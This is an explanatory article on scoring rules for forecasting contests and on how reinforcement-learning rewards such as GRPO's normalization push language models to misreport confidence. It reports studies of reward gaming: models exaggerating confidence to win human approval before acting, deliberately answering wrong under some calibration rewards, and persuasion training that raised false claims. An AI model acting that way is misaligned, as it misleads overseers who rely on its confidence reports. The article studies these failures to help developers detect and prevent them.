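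Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on two past competitions. One was the 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, with 50 questions and 1,683 people who answered all of them. The other was a US government forecasting programme, with 58 questions and 304 active users. The researchers repeatedly drew between 5 and 40 questions at random, scored everyone on them in both ways, and checked which score better predicted the entrants' Brier scores on ten other questions. The WOMAC score predicted them better in both data sets, though its advantage was smaller in the government data. The results changed little when the researchers varied the share of peers in the average or, in the blog contest, reduced the field to 100 entrants.

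These tests measure the accuracy of selection, but they can't show whether people would report honestly under WOMAC, because the forecasts came from contests with other rules. The theoretical guarantee of honesty is also incomplete. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium (each entrant's best policy if everyone else is honest) when the organizer scores reports against the true values. The proof also assumes that questions are independent and alike, that entrants' errors are independent, and that each entrant considers values close to her own estimate the most likely. There is no such proof for scoring against an average of peers, which they say is too complex to analyse directly.

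Entrants may try to predict their peers' reports instead of reporting their own beliefs. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this unlikely because WOMAC selects the peers by their accuracy on real outcomes. That keeps weak forecasters from setting the standard, but it doesn't help someone who knows more than the strong ones. Suppose Ann has learned something that raises her belief to 0.9, and she expects the best peers to average 0.6. If they do, she receives a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 0.9, whether or not the event happens, and no penalty for reporting 0.6. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty would be 0.09 for reporting 0.9 and 0.18 for reporting 0.6. The best peers' average is especially easy to guess when a market price is public.

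Language models tend to share errors, which breaks WOMAC's assumption of independence. A developer who enters several variants could also influence the standard they are scored against. With 100 entrants, the top 5% is about five peers, so if the developer had six nearly identical variants at the top, WOMAC would score them mostly against one another. An organizer would at least have to exclude a developer's other entries from the standard when scoring any one of them.

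### Can an organizer defend a random winner?

Srinivasan and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody has used the lotteries or noisy selection in a meaningful competition, and they give the randomness as one important reason. An organizer would have to tell the entrant with the best score that she lost a draw to someone who forecast worse, and convince everyone that the draw was fair. The strongest forecasters, whose chances of winning fall most, might not enter.

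A fair answer to this objection is that ordinary contests are already partly lotteries. In the simulations of Kaggle's basketball contest, an entry with the exact probability of every game won only 16% of the time. But entrants accept luck in the games more readily than luck in a draw, and the noise needed for honest reporting adds to the luck in the outcomes. WOMAC avoids the objection but has another drawback, since a forecaster who is right about an event that surprised everyone else can lose points for disagreeing with the favourites.

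Often the organizer doesn't need a single winner, and then she can have exact honesty without a draw. The formula for the one-question lottery also works as a way to divide money. Instead of giving Ann a 36.5% chance of $1,000, the organizer pays her $365. For a longer contest, she uses average Brier scores over all the questions:

award = (pool/n) × (1 + others' average Brier score − own average Brier score)

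The awards always add up to the pool, and nobody has to pay in. Honest reports maximize an entrant's expected award even if the questions are correlated, as long as entrants care only about the expected amount. Cash awards make risk aversion matter again, but the stakes on each question are usually small. With a $50,000 pool, 100 entrants and 300 questions, a single forecast can change its author's award by at most about $2.

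Such awards are unexciting because they differ so little. With the same figures, an entrant with an average Brier score of 0.10 gets $550 when the others average 0.20, and the typical rival gets about $500. Metaculus squares its totals to avoid dividing the money so evenly. The formula also pays people just for entering, so a developer could collect a second share by entering a copy of the same model. The lotteries have the same weakness, because every new entry gets its own chance of winning. Limiting each developer to one entry solves this. So does funding the whole pool from entry fees, because a typical copy then only earns back its fee.

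A benchmark with no prize money can publish each model's average score with an uncertainty interval. For the two forecasters who report 0.7 and 0.6, the expected gap between their average scores after 100 questions is 0.01 and the 95% margin of error is about 0.018, so the organizer has no good reason to name either the winner. This method needs no random draw or special scoring, and the average score still rewards honesty.

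If readers adopt whichever model is in the top row of the table, developers still compete for first place, even when the table shows intervals. Giving a badge to every model whose interval overlaps the leader's would create a new threshold to aim for, and bolder reports could help a model reach it by widening its interval. The incentive to be honest survives only if the benefits of a better score, such as money, attention or use, grow roughly in proportion to the score.

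## Turning scores into a training reward

A developer who trains a model by reinforcement learning can meet that condition exactly by setting the reward for each report equal to its Brier or log score. But the training algorithm transforms the reward before using it, and one very popular algorithm for language models includes a step that rewards exaggeration.

Algorithms in this family, called *policy-gradient* methods, rely on a model's output being partly random, so that one prompt can produce many different answers. The algorithm samples some answers, computes a reward for each, and subtracts the reward the model usually gets on that prompt. The result is the answer's *advantage*. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. After many steps,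 the model mostly gives the kind of answer that earned the highest average reward.

These methods differ in how they estimate the usual reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict it, which is expensive. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

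Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, call GRPO the de facto standard for training language models to reason. DeepSeek designed it for mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. In forecasting, the scores of all the reports in a group depend on the same outcome, which is whether the event happened.

### Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread

Suppose a model believes that an event has a probability of 0.8, and the algorithm samples the reports 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed. The last two columns average over the outcomes using the belief of 0.8:

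| Report | Reward minus mean, event happens | Reward minus mean, event does not happen | Expected advantage, no division | Expected advantage, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.043 | +0.157 | −0.003 | −0.81 |
| 0.8 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.17 |
| 0.9 | +0.037 | −0.163 | −0.003 | +0.64 |

Without the division, training favors the honest report over both of the others. With it, training favors 0.9 most.

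Subtracting the mean does no harm because it takes the same amount off every reward in the group and leaves the differences between them unchanged. It does make the updates slightly smaller, because each report's own reward is part of the mean. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that with G reports in a group, the expected update is exactly 1 − 1/G times what it would be without the subtraction. With 16 reports, the model learns about 6% more slowly but in the same direction. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) avoids this by comparing each report's reward with the mean reward of the others.

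Division is different because the standard deviation depends on the outcome. In the example, it is 0.033 if the event happens and 0.131 if it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers gives about four times as much weight to the cases where the event happens, just as the bank's fraud detector gave extra weight to fraudulent payments. Ye and colleagues work out the effective target for any number of possible outcomes. If the belief in outcome k is pₖ, and σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards when k happens, the target for outcome k is

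qₖ = (pₖ/σₖ) / (p₁/σ₁ + p₂/σ₂ + …)

This equals the belief only if the standard deviations are all the same. In practice the algorithm adds a tiny constant, such as 0.000001, to each σ to avoid dividing by zero. The result holds for one fixed body of evidence and in the limit of very large groups, so sampling more reports per question doesn't remove the distortion. Training on more questions doesn't remove it either, because the algorithm divides by σ separately for each question.

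### How a belief of 0.8 drifts toward 1

The target moves as the model trains, because the standard deviations depend on the reports that the model currently gives. Suppose its reports on a yes-or-no question are tightly grouped around r, with a small standard deviation s. Near r, the Brier reward changes at a rate of 2(1 − r) per unit of report if the event happens and 2r if it doesn't. The standard deviations of the rewards are therefore about

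σ₁ = 2(1 − r)s if the event happens

σ₀ = 2rs if it does not

The event's occurrence gets extra weight by a factor of σ₀/σ₁ = r/(1 − r), which is the odds of r. So

odds of the target = (odds of the belief) × (odds of r)

In log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), the target is the sum of the belief and the current report. If a model with belief 0.8 reports honestly, the target odds are 4 × 4 = 16, which is a probability of 0.94. Once its reports have moved to 0.94, the target is 0.985, and after that 0.996. With a belief of 0.6, the target rises more slowly, to 0.69, 0.77 and then 0.84. For any belief above one half, the target is higher than the current report, so the reports can settle only at the top of the scale. For beliefs below one half, the reports drift toward 0 in the same way.

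The log score and every other smooth, strictly proper score give the same formula. Under these scores, r is the best report for a belief of r, so a tiny change in the report must gain as much in one outcome as it loses in the other, after weighting by probability. The ratio of the two rates at which the score changes is therefore (1 − r)/r.

Another way to see the problem is to write out the advantage. For a report x in the tight group, it is about (x − r)/s if the event happens and −(x − r)/s if it doesn't, which averages to

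(2p − 1)(x − r)/s

This is a straight line in x, so dividing by the standard deviation turns the Brier score into the improper linear score. In a group of two, the result is exact however far apart the reports are, because the better report always gets the same positive advantage and the worse one the same negative advantage, whatever the gap between their scores. GRPO with two samples therefore counts wins on each item, and the best strategy under that rule is to report 0 or 1.

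The distortion may be absent at the start of training. If the reports are spread evenly over the scale, the two standard deviations are equal and the target equals the belief. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, simulated this for a true probability of 0.7. The advantages were close to correct when the reports were evenly spread. When the reports clustered around 0.7, GRPO gave the more confident ones advantages that were too high, and the error was larger when they clustered near 1. A model can therefore show no sign of the problem early in training and become overconfident as its reports grow more consistent.

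### What happened in training runs

Bereket and Leskovec then trained models with GRPO, GRPO without the division, RLOO and PPO, always using the log score as the reward. To measure calibration error, they sorted the reports into ten bands and averaged the gaps between the mean report and the frequency of the event in each band.

Their first task used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each category with its own known probability of "yes". A minimal model learned which of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, to report for each category. Under GRPO, it ended up reporting 0.99 for every category with a true probability above one half and 0.01 for every category below. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

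The second task used real biology and Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. Each question asked how likely it was that suppressing a certain gene in human cells would strongly affect a certain pattern of gene activity. The results on genes held out from training were similar:

| Method | Calibration error, artificial task | Accuracy, artificial task | Calibration error, gene task | Accuracy, gene task |
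|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

Accuracy here means the share of questions on which the report was on the correct side of one half. It hardly differs between methods, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. On the artificial task, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question got a higher report than a randomly chosen "no" question was 0.75 under GRPO and 0.82 under the other methods. GRPO ranked questions worse because it had squeezed all the probabilities into two values.

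The gene experiment probably shows more damage than a careful developer would see. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated every model at the same late point in training, but the GRPO model's reward on validation questions had begun to fall early on, so someone watching that reward could have stopped sooner. They also tested whether clipping could instead explain the poor calibration. GRPO and PPO use clipping to limit how far one batch of data can move the model, which biases the updates slightly. On the artificial task, even very heavy clipping made almost no difference to calibration.

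Ye and colleagues ran a larger test with GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searched a news archive before forecasting events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecast each event on several dates, and every forecast was scored against the same outcome. Reusing the outcome is safe because a sum of proper scores preserves the incentive to be honest even when the items are correlated. They trained one pair of models on the Brier score and another on the log score. The models in each pair differed only in whether GRPO divided by the standard deviation.

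Many of the questions had more than two options, so the Brier score used here adds the squared errors over all options. It runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. The untrained model scored 0.731. After training with the Brier reward, the score was 0.763 with division and 0.673 without. After training with the log reward, it was 0.779 with division and 0.687 without. The models trained with division therefore ended up worse than the untrained model. Differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

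Unusable answers account for roughly half of the first gap. The model trained on the Brier reward with division gave 121 of them out of 3,188, each of which got the worst possible score, while its partner gave three. In the log pair, the counts were 10 and 13, so unusable answers explain none of that pair's gap. Each pair also compares single training runs, and the reported uncertainty covers the choice of questions but not random variation between training runs.

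In these runs, the models trained with division were overconfident, but Ye and colleagues caution that this isn't inevitable. They prove that division makes forecasts sharper if the likelier outcomes have the smaller standard deviations. Otherwise it can flatten a forecast or shift probability from one option to another. Even on a yes-or-no question, a model with a belief of 0.8 that currently reports around 0.3 has a target of 0.63, which is underconfident. Its reports will later overshoot its belief, but a developer who stopped training before then would see underconfidence.

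### Why developers divide anyway

Dividing by the standard deviation helps when answers are scored only as right or wrong. Suppose a model solves one math problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. The standard deviations of their rewards are 0.5 and 0.14, so division doubles the update on the first problem and multiplies the update on the second by about seven. Ge and colleagues show that this scaling is sensible. When a model almost always fails or succeeds on a problem, its success rate responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, so the algorithm can safely take a larger step.

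They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that division gives a better guarantee on the speed of learning when the average standard deviation is below 0.4. A problem that the model solves 20% or 80% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the condition tends to hold when the model solves most problems less than 20% or more than 80% of the time. In tests on two sets of math problems, division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly in the middle of training. With 7 billion parameters, they could not distinguish the results with and without division.

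This is consistent with the forecasting results because the reward in a math problem depends only on the problem and the answer, so the standard deviation is fixed for a given problem and the current model. Dividing by it changes how much the model learns from each problem but not which answer is best. In forecasting, an outside event determines the standard deviation, so dividing by it changes which report is best.

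A model that states its confidence in its own answers is somewhere in between. If its answers to a question vary, some samples in the group are right and others wrong. In a large group, the standard deviation is then nearly the same every time, so dividing by it does almost no harm. If the model always gives the same answer, the samples are all right or all wrong, and the full distortion returns.

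For forecasting, the simplest fix is to leave out the division, as Ye and colleagues did in their main experiments. Their best model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. A developer who wants the rewards on a standard scale can divide by a number fixed in advance, such as the standard deviation from earlier batches. Ge and colleagues also propose a variant that keeps the division but selects each question with a probability proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. The two effects cancel, so on average the update points in the same direction as it would without either. In principle this would protect forecasts too, though they tested it only on math.

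### Keeping only the best attempt

Developers often let a model attempt a problem k times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. This measure, called pass@k, makes sense for programs because someone can run the tests and pick out the one that works. For forecasts, it would reward the best of k scores, but nobody can pick out the best forecast until the outcome is known.

Two attempts are enough to make it fail. If the model can coordinate them, it reports 0 in one and 1 in the other. One of these reports is certain to be perfect, whatever the model believes, so the reports are no longer informative.

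Sampling the attempts independently makes coordination impossible but doesn't help much. If a model with belief 0.8 reports 0.8 on all eight attempts, its best attempt has an expected Brier loss of 0.16. If it instead reports 1 with probability 55% and 0 otherwise, its best attempt incurs a loss only when all eight reports are wrong, and the expected loss falls to 0.003. The reports are also nearly useless as evidence of the belief. Among strategies that report only 0 or 1, a model with belief 0.99 does best by reporting 1 on just 66% of its attempts. Adding questions doesn't weaken the incentive to misreport, because the best attempt is chosen separately for each question.

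*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gets the benefits of several attempts without this problem by training a model to list several different answers in one response, with a confidence for each. The reward counts the correct answers, which amounts to pass@k when only one answer is correct. It then subtracts the *average* Brier score of the confidences over the whole list, so an absurd confidence on one answer lowers the reward even if the next answer is perfect.

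On a medical test where the model listed three possible diagnoses, this training scored 0.77 on the measure of correct diagnoses found, compared with 0.65 for a single-answer model sampled three times. But the accuracy of the top diagnosis fell from 55% to 43%. The method therefore suits users who want a list of possibilities more than those who want one answer.

### Rewarding a model for beating a rival

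A developer can also compare outputs and reward the one that wins. If each contest compares forecasts of a single event and a proper score picks the winner, the win-rate argument applies, and the model does best by reporting 0 or 1. The judge makes no mistakes here, so the distortion comes entirely from counting wins. Many real contests have the additional problem that the judge rewards something other than truth.

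El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the version the majority preferred. In some runs, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

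Both models became more persuasive than before training and, on most measures, less truthful. These are the percentages of messages in which another model, GPT-4o, found false claims:

| Type of false claim | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented product | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Misrepresented product | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
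| Election disinformation | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Election disinformation | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media disinformation | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media disinformation | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post said 80. In another, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. The prompts had told the models to stay truthful. The changes are mostly small in absolute terms, and two results do not fit the pattern well. Llama's social media posts became more accurate even as they won more often. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by half, while the model's win rate against its untrained version improved by less than one percentage point.

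The experiment doesn't show that competition caused the falsehoods. The simulated people saw only the two messages, without the product description or the news article, so they couldn't check which was accurate. Asking the same audience to rate each message separately would also have rewarded an appealing falsehood. Separating the effect of competition from the effect of rewarding appeal would take two more conditions: one with the same audience but no contest, and one with a contest judged on accuracy. El and Zou ran neither, so their result is good evidence about rewarding appeal but only weak evidence about rewarding wins.

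Human participants partly shared the GPT-4o-mini audience's taste. When they compared product descriptions from Llama before and after training, they preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%.

### Adding a reward for correct answers

A model that answers questions and states its confidence needs a reason to do both well. The Brier score alone rewards useless answers with a stated confidence of 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a point for a correct answer:

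reward = y − (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). For any given answer, the extra point doesn't depend on c, so honest confidence is still best. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states c = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be correct.

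The log score doesn't work in the same way. When one point for a correct answer is added to the log score, a model that honestly reports a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. If it instead gives an answer that is almost certainly wrong, with a confidence near 0, its expected reward is about 0. The wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the model's best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right.

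In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. A model trained only on correctness got 63.0% of the answers right, with a calibration error of 0.37. These numbers add up to 1, as they would if the model claimed certainty about every answer. The RLCR model got 62.1% right, with a calibration error of 0.03. On math problems, RLCR reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. The improvement partly carried over to six other tests the models hadn't trained on, where the calibration error was 0.21 for RLCR and 0.46 for correctness-only training.

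*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives an exact test for any reward of this type. Write f(c) for the reward when the answer is correct and g(c) for the reward when it is wrong. The reward favors both honest confidence and the best available answer if two conditions hold:

- f′(c)/(1 − c) = −g′(c)/c at every confidence c, and this common value is positive.
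- At a confidence of 0, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first condition makes honest confidence the best report, and the second removes the motive for sabotage. If the developer multiplies the Brier term by k, a correct answer at zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so k must be at most 1 to remove that motive. With k = 2, a model earns more by deliberately giving a wrong answer at zero confidence whenever its best answer is less than 50% likely to be right. With k = 10, that threshold rises to 90%. A developer who increases k to improve calibration can therefore end up with a model that fails on purpose.

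Damani and colleagues proved their result for bounded scores, but the newer test shows that the penalty for false certainty can be unlimited. For example, a reward of c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one satisfies both conditions, although the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the confidence c approaches 1. The ordinary log score fails because its penalty for a correct answer also grows without limit as confidence approaches 0. Some developers limit that penalty by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. Even then, a correct answer would need a bonus of about seven points instead of one. The limit also makes the log score slightly improper, as Ye and colleagues point out, since a forecaster whose belief is 0.9995 would expect a better score from reporting 1.

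The same paper connects these rewards to exams in which the penalty for errors sets a threshold for how confident a model should be before answering. If a model took such an exam at many thresholds at once, answering wherever its stated confidence was above the threshold, its total score would be a reward that satisfies both conditions. RLCR amounts to such an exam with more weight on low thresholds than high ones.

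Satisfying the conditions doesn't guarantee a calibrated model. Two rewards can have the same best report even if one penalizes overconfidence more and the other penalizes underconfidence more. In the paper's experiments, trained models tended to err in the direction their reward penalized less. An evaluator who sees mild overconfidence after training on a proper reward should therefore consider incomplete training before assuming that the reward favors overconfidence.

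### Adding a reward for confidence

RLCR stays proper because the added reward depends on the answer, not on the stated confidence. Suppose instead that an agent must state its confidence before acting, and it acts without asking a human only if that confidence is high enough. If a blocked action earns no task reward, the agent has an incentive to state higher confidence regardless of accuracy, even if the developer never meant to reward this.

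Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyze an agent that earns a proper score with weight w_C and a reward for acting alone with weight w_A. They prove that honest confidence is no longer best whenever the chance of approval depends on the stated confidence. In the simplest case, the chance of approval equals the stated confidence, the task reward is 1 and the score is the Brier score. The agent then maximizes −w_C(c − p)² + w_A·c, and its best report is

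c = p + w_A/(2w_C)

up to a limit of 1. If acting alone has a fifth of the weight of the Brier score, an agent with belief 0.7 should report 0.8. Small misreports cost so little under the Brier score that even a tiny bonus makes some exaggeration worthwhile. More tasks don't help, because the same trade-off applies to each one.

They also tested the prediction with language models across 540 configurations, sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. The selected responses showed the predicted inflation, as did those from two further families of open models. This method selects among existing outputs rather than training the model, but a developer who keeps the best of several checkpoints applies the same kind of selection pressure.

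Most real approval rules have a sharp threshold. Suppose the human approves any action with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, and approval is worth 0.04 on the scale of the Brier score. An agent with belief 0.6 loses only 0.01 in expected score by reporting 0.7, so it exaggerates to win approval. Every agent with a belief between 0.5 and 0.7 does the same, because exaggerating by less than 0.2 loses less than 0.04. The human wanted to approve only actions with at least a 70% chance of success, but ends up approving some with barely a 50% chance.

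*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that the human can still make the right decisions by anticipating the exaggeration. In the example, she should raise the threshold to 0.9. An agent with a belief of 0.7 would then have to exaggerate by 0.2 to be approved, and the penalty for this exactly equals the benefit of approval, so only agents with higher beliefs gain by reporting at least 0.9. She approves the same actions as she would if she could observe the beliefs directly, although every agent with a belief between 0.7 and 0.9 reports 0.9.

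This repair requires her to know how much approval is worth to the agent, which is hard to measure in a trained model. It also fails if approval is worth too much. If approval is worth more than 0.09 in this example, an agent with a belief slightly below 0.7 would gain even by claiming certainty, so no threshold could screen it out.

Developers sometimes add a bonus that has the opposite effect, favoring reports closer to 50%. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents in text-based games to state, at every step, their probability of succeeding. One of the rewards was a Brier score plus 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), where c is the stated probability. The added term was meant to keep c from collapsing to 0 or 1. With it, an agent whose true chance of success is p does best by reporting (p + 0.2)/1.4, which is 79% when p is 90% and 21% when p is 10%.

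Another of Hathidara's rewards gave successes and failures equal total weight within each group of attempts at a task. So at the first step, before the attempts diverge, a confidence of 0.5 earns the highest reward in any group with both results, whether the agent succeeded in one of six attempts or five of six.

Even so, Hathidara's rewards reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The untrained agent was so badly calibrated that even a reward with a slightly wrong target improved its calibration considerably. As the agent improves, more of its remaining errors will be ones that the reward encourages. A developer who needs the extra term early in training can reduce its weight to zero later, so that only the proper score determines the final updates.

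## Testing an evaluation for gains from misreporting

Real evaluations often combine several of these choices. A team might divide each Brier score by a baseline's, take the median across categories and keep the checkpoint with the best result. No single formula covers every combination, but a developer can test any of them in four steps, before she trains anything:

1. Write the reward as a function of everything it depends on: all the model's reports, all the outcomes and the rivals' reports. Include whatever happens after scoring, such as discarding unreadable answers or rescaling inside the training algorithm.
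2. Check whether the reward is a sum of proper item scores with weights fixed in advance. If it is, honest reports are best and the test is over.
3. If not, simulate an honest model with known beliefs, stretch its log-odds by a factor k, and find the k with the best expected reward.
4. Repeat with more items, correlated items and stronger rivals.

For step 2, she can change one report and hold everything else fixed. In a sum with fixed weights, the effect on the total depends only on that item's outcome. If the effect also depends on another item or on a rival, the reward isn't such a sum. The score on each item must also be proper, like the Brier score, which rules out the linear score.

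An evaluation that fails step 2 may still be harmless. The Brier Index fails it, but the gain from misreporting is negligible when there are hundreds of independent items. The simulation measures how large the gain is.

### A worked simulation

The developer chooses the beliefs herself and draws each outcome with the believed probability, so the honest model is calibrated by construction. The best k depends on the mix of beliefs, so she should choose a realistic one, such as a real model's past reports after correction for miscalibration. She then computes

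odds of the report = (odds of the belief)^k

With k = 1, the model reports its probabilities honestly. A k above 1 makes the reports more extreme, a k between 0 and 1 makes them less extreme, and an unlimited k turns every report into 0 or 1.

Suppose a long test has independent items, half with a belief of 0.6 and half with a belief of 0.9. The Brier scores give these results, where lower is better:

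| Aggregate | k = 1 (0.60 and 0.90) | k = 2 (0.69 and 0.99) | k unlimited (1 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.165 | 0.173 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.160 | 0.095 | 0 |
| Mean after dropping the worst 20% | 0.088 | 0.066 | 0.063 |

Honest reports do best only under the mean. With honest reports, 45% of the items score 0.01, 30% score 0.16, 20% score 0.36 and 5% score 0.81. Dropping the worst fifth of scores removes all of the 0.81s and three quarters of the 0.36s, which provide most of the evidence against bolder reports.

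Three values of k are too few to find the best one. In a finer search, the trimmed mean is best when k is about 4.4, where the reports are 0.86 and 0.9999 and the result is 0.054.

The developer should use the same simulated outcomes for every k, because most of the random variation then cancels out when she compares them. In this example, about 330 simulated items are enough to tell k = 1 from k = 2 on the mean. With fresh outcomes for each k, she would need about 6,400.

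Repeating the simulation with more items shows whether a longer test reduces the gain from misreporting, as with the Brier Index, or increases it, as with the median.

Correlation between events can change the best k. Suppose a single random draw determines every outcome in the test. 60% of the time every event happens, 30% of the time only the events with a belief of 0.9 happen, and 10% of the time none do. The beliefs are the same as before, but the best k for the trimmed mean falls from 4.4 to about 1.1. For the median it falls from unlimited to 1, because the two middle scores now come from different halves of the test and their average equals the mean. A developer who simulated only this case would wrongly conclude that the median is safe.

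The simulation should also try adding a constant to every log-odds, because testing only stretches can miss a gain from misreporting. Suppose half the beliefs are 0.3 and half are 0.7, and the evaluator counts the Brier score five times whenever the event happens. The effective targets are 0.68 and 0.92, so both groups need to move up. Stretching moves them in opposite directions, so the best k is exactly 1. If rivals affect the reward, the simulation should also try moving reports toward and away from theirs. A search that finds no gain is good evidence that misreporting doesn't help, but not proof, since some untried misreport may still increase the reward.

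### Signs in a trained model

Nobody can observe a trained model's beliefs directly, so the evidence must come from its results. The clearest sign of a distorted reward is that the aggregate improves during training while a proper score on held-out items gets worse and accuracy stays flat. New knowledge would normally improve all three. Stretching does not change accuracy because it never moves a report across one half.

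Tracking two proper scores is useful because a decline in one might only mean that training favoured another. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. In the GRPO experiments by Ye and colleagues, dividing by the standard deviation worsened both the log score and the Brier score. For the pair trained on the Brier score, the log score was −2.01 with division and −1.52 without.

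Calibration error can't replace the proper score, because a model can bring it to zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, a reward that adds a Brier term to a point for correctness. Calibration error fell, but the model got no better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a harder set of math problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only about 10% lower.

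Reports that bunch at a few values, especially near 0 and 1, are another warning sign, though they can have causes other than a score that rewards misreporting. Wang and colleagues found that three models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses even before this training. Reinforcement learning can only learn from values the model tries, so it hardly changed how often the models gave these low values.

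The developer can separate the effect of the reward from such causes by training a second model from the same starting point on the same data, with a plain proper score as its reward. Both models will share the other causes, so a difference between them that recurs over several runs must come from the reward.

### Splitting the Brier score

Knowing that a Brier score is poor doesn't tell the developer whether the model lacks information or reports it badly. Murphy published a way to separate the two in 1973. Group the items by report. Let fⱼ be the share of items with report rⱼ, hⱼ the frequency of the event among them, and h the frequency over the whole test. Then

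mean Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = sum of fⱼ(rⱼ − hⱼ)²

resolution = sum of fⱼ(hⱼ − h)²

uncertainty = h(1 − h)

Reliability measures the gap between what the model reports and what happens, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the reports sort the items into likelier and less likely ones, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the test. For the worked example, with one further model that knows only the overall frequency, the split is:

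| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 0.6 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.165 |
| Stretched with k = 2 | 0.0081 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.173 |
| Always reports 1 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.250 |
| Always reports 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.188 |

Stretching reports moderately affects only reliability, while missing knowledge affects only resolution. Stretching them all the way to 1 damages both, because different beliefs then produce the same report. In the GRPO experiments, Ye and colleagues traced most of the harm to reliability.

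In a recent biology benchmark, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 experimental results and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Half the hypotheses were true, so always reporting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277, which on its own suggests that it couldn't tell true hypotheses from false ones. But its resolution was 0.050 and its reliability term was 0.079, so with the same information and calibrated reports it would have scored about 0.20. A small open model that the researchers trained on the Brier score reached 0.193. Its resolution was only slightly higher than Opus's, at 0.058, and about nine tenths of its lead came from its lower reliability term.

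A bad reliability term doesn't show that anyone rewarded misreporting. Opus had no training on this benchmark, so the benchmark's scoring can't have caused its errors. Resolution can also mislead, because it can come from trivial cues. When Hathidara trained agents to predict their own success in text-based games, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output ranked successes above failures 79% of the time in one game, compared with 68% for the trained agent's stated confidence.

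The formula is exact only when the model uses a limited set of reports. Otherwise the evaluator has to group nearby reports into bins, often ten of equal width. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, did this with 350 predictions per agent, and the score computed from the three terms differed from the actual Brier score by at most about 0.002. With a small sample, the results can depend heavily on the number of bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan plotted event frequencies against 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and the plot changed drastically between 9, 10 and 11 bins.

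Binning can also hide information that stretching preserves. With k = 6, the reports in the worked example become 0.92 and 0.999998. Both fall in the top one of ten bins, so the measured resolution is zero, although the two groups are still perfectly distinguishable.

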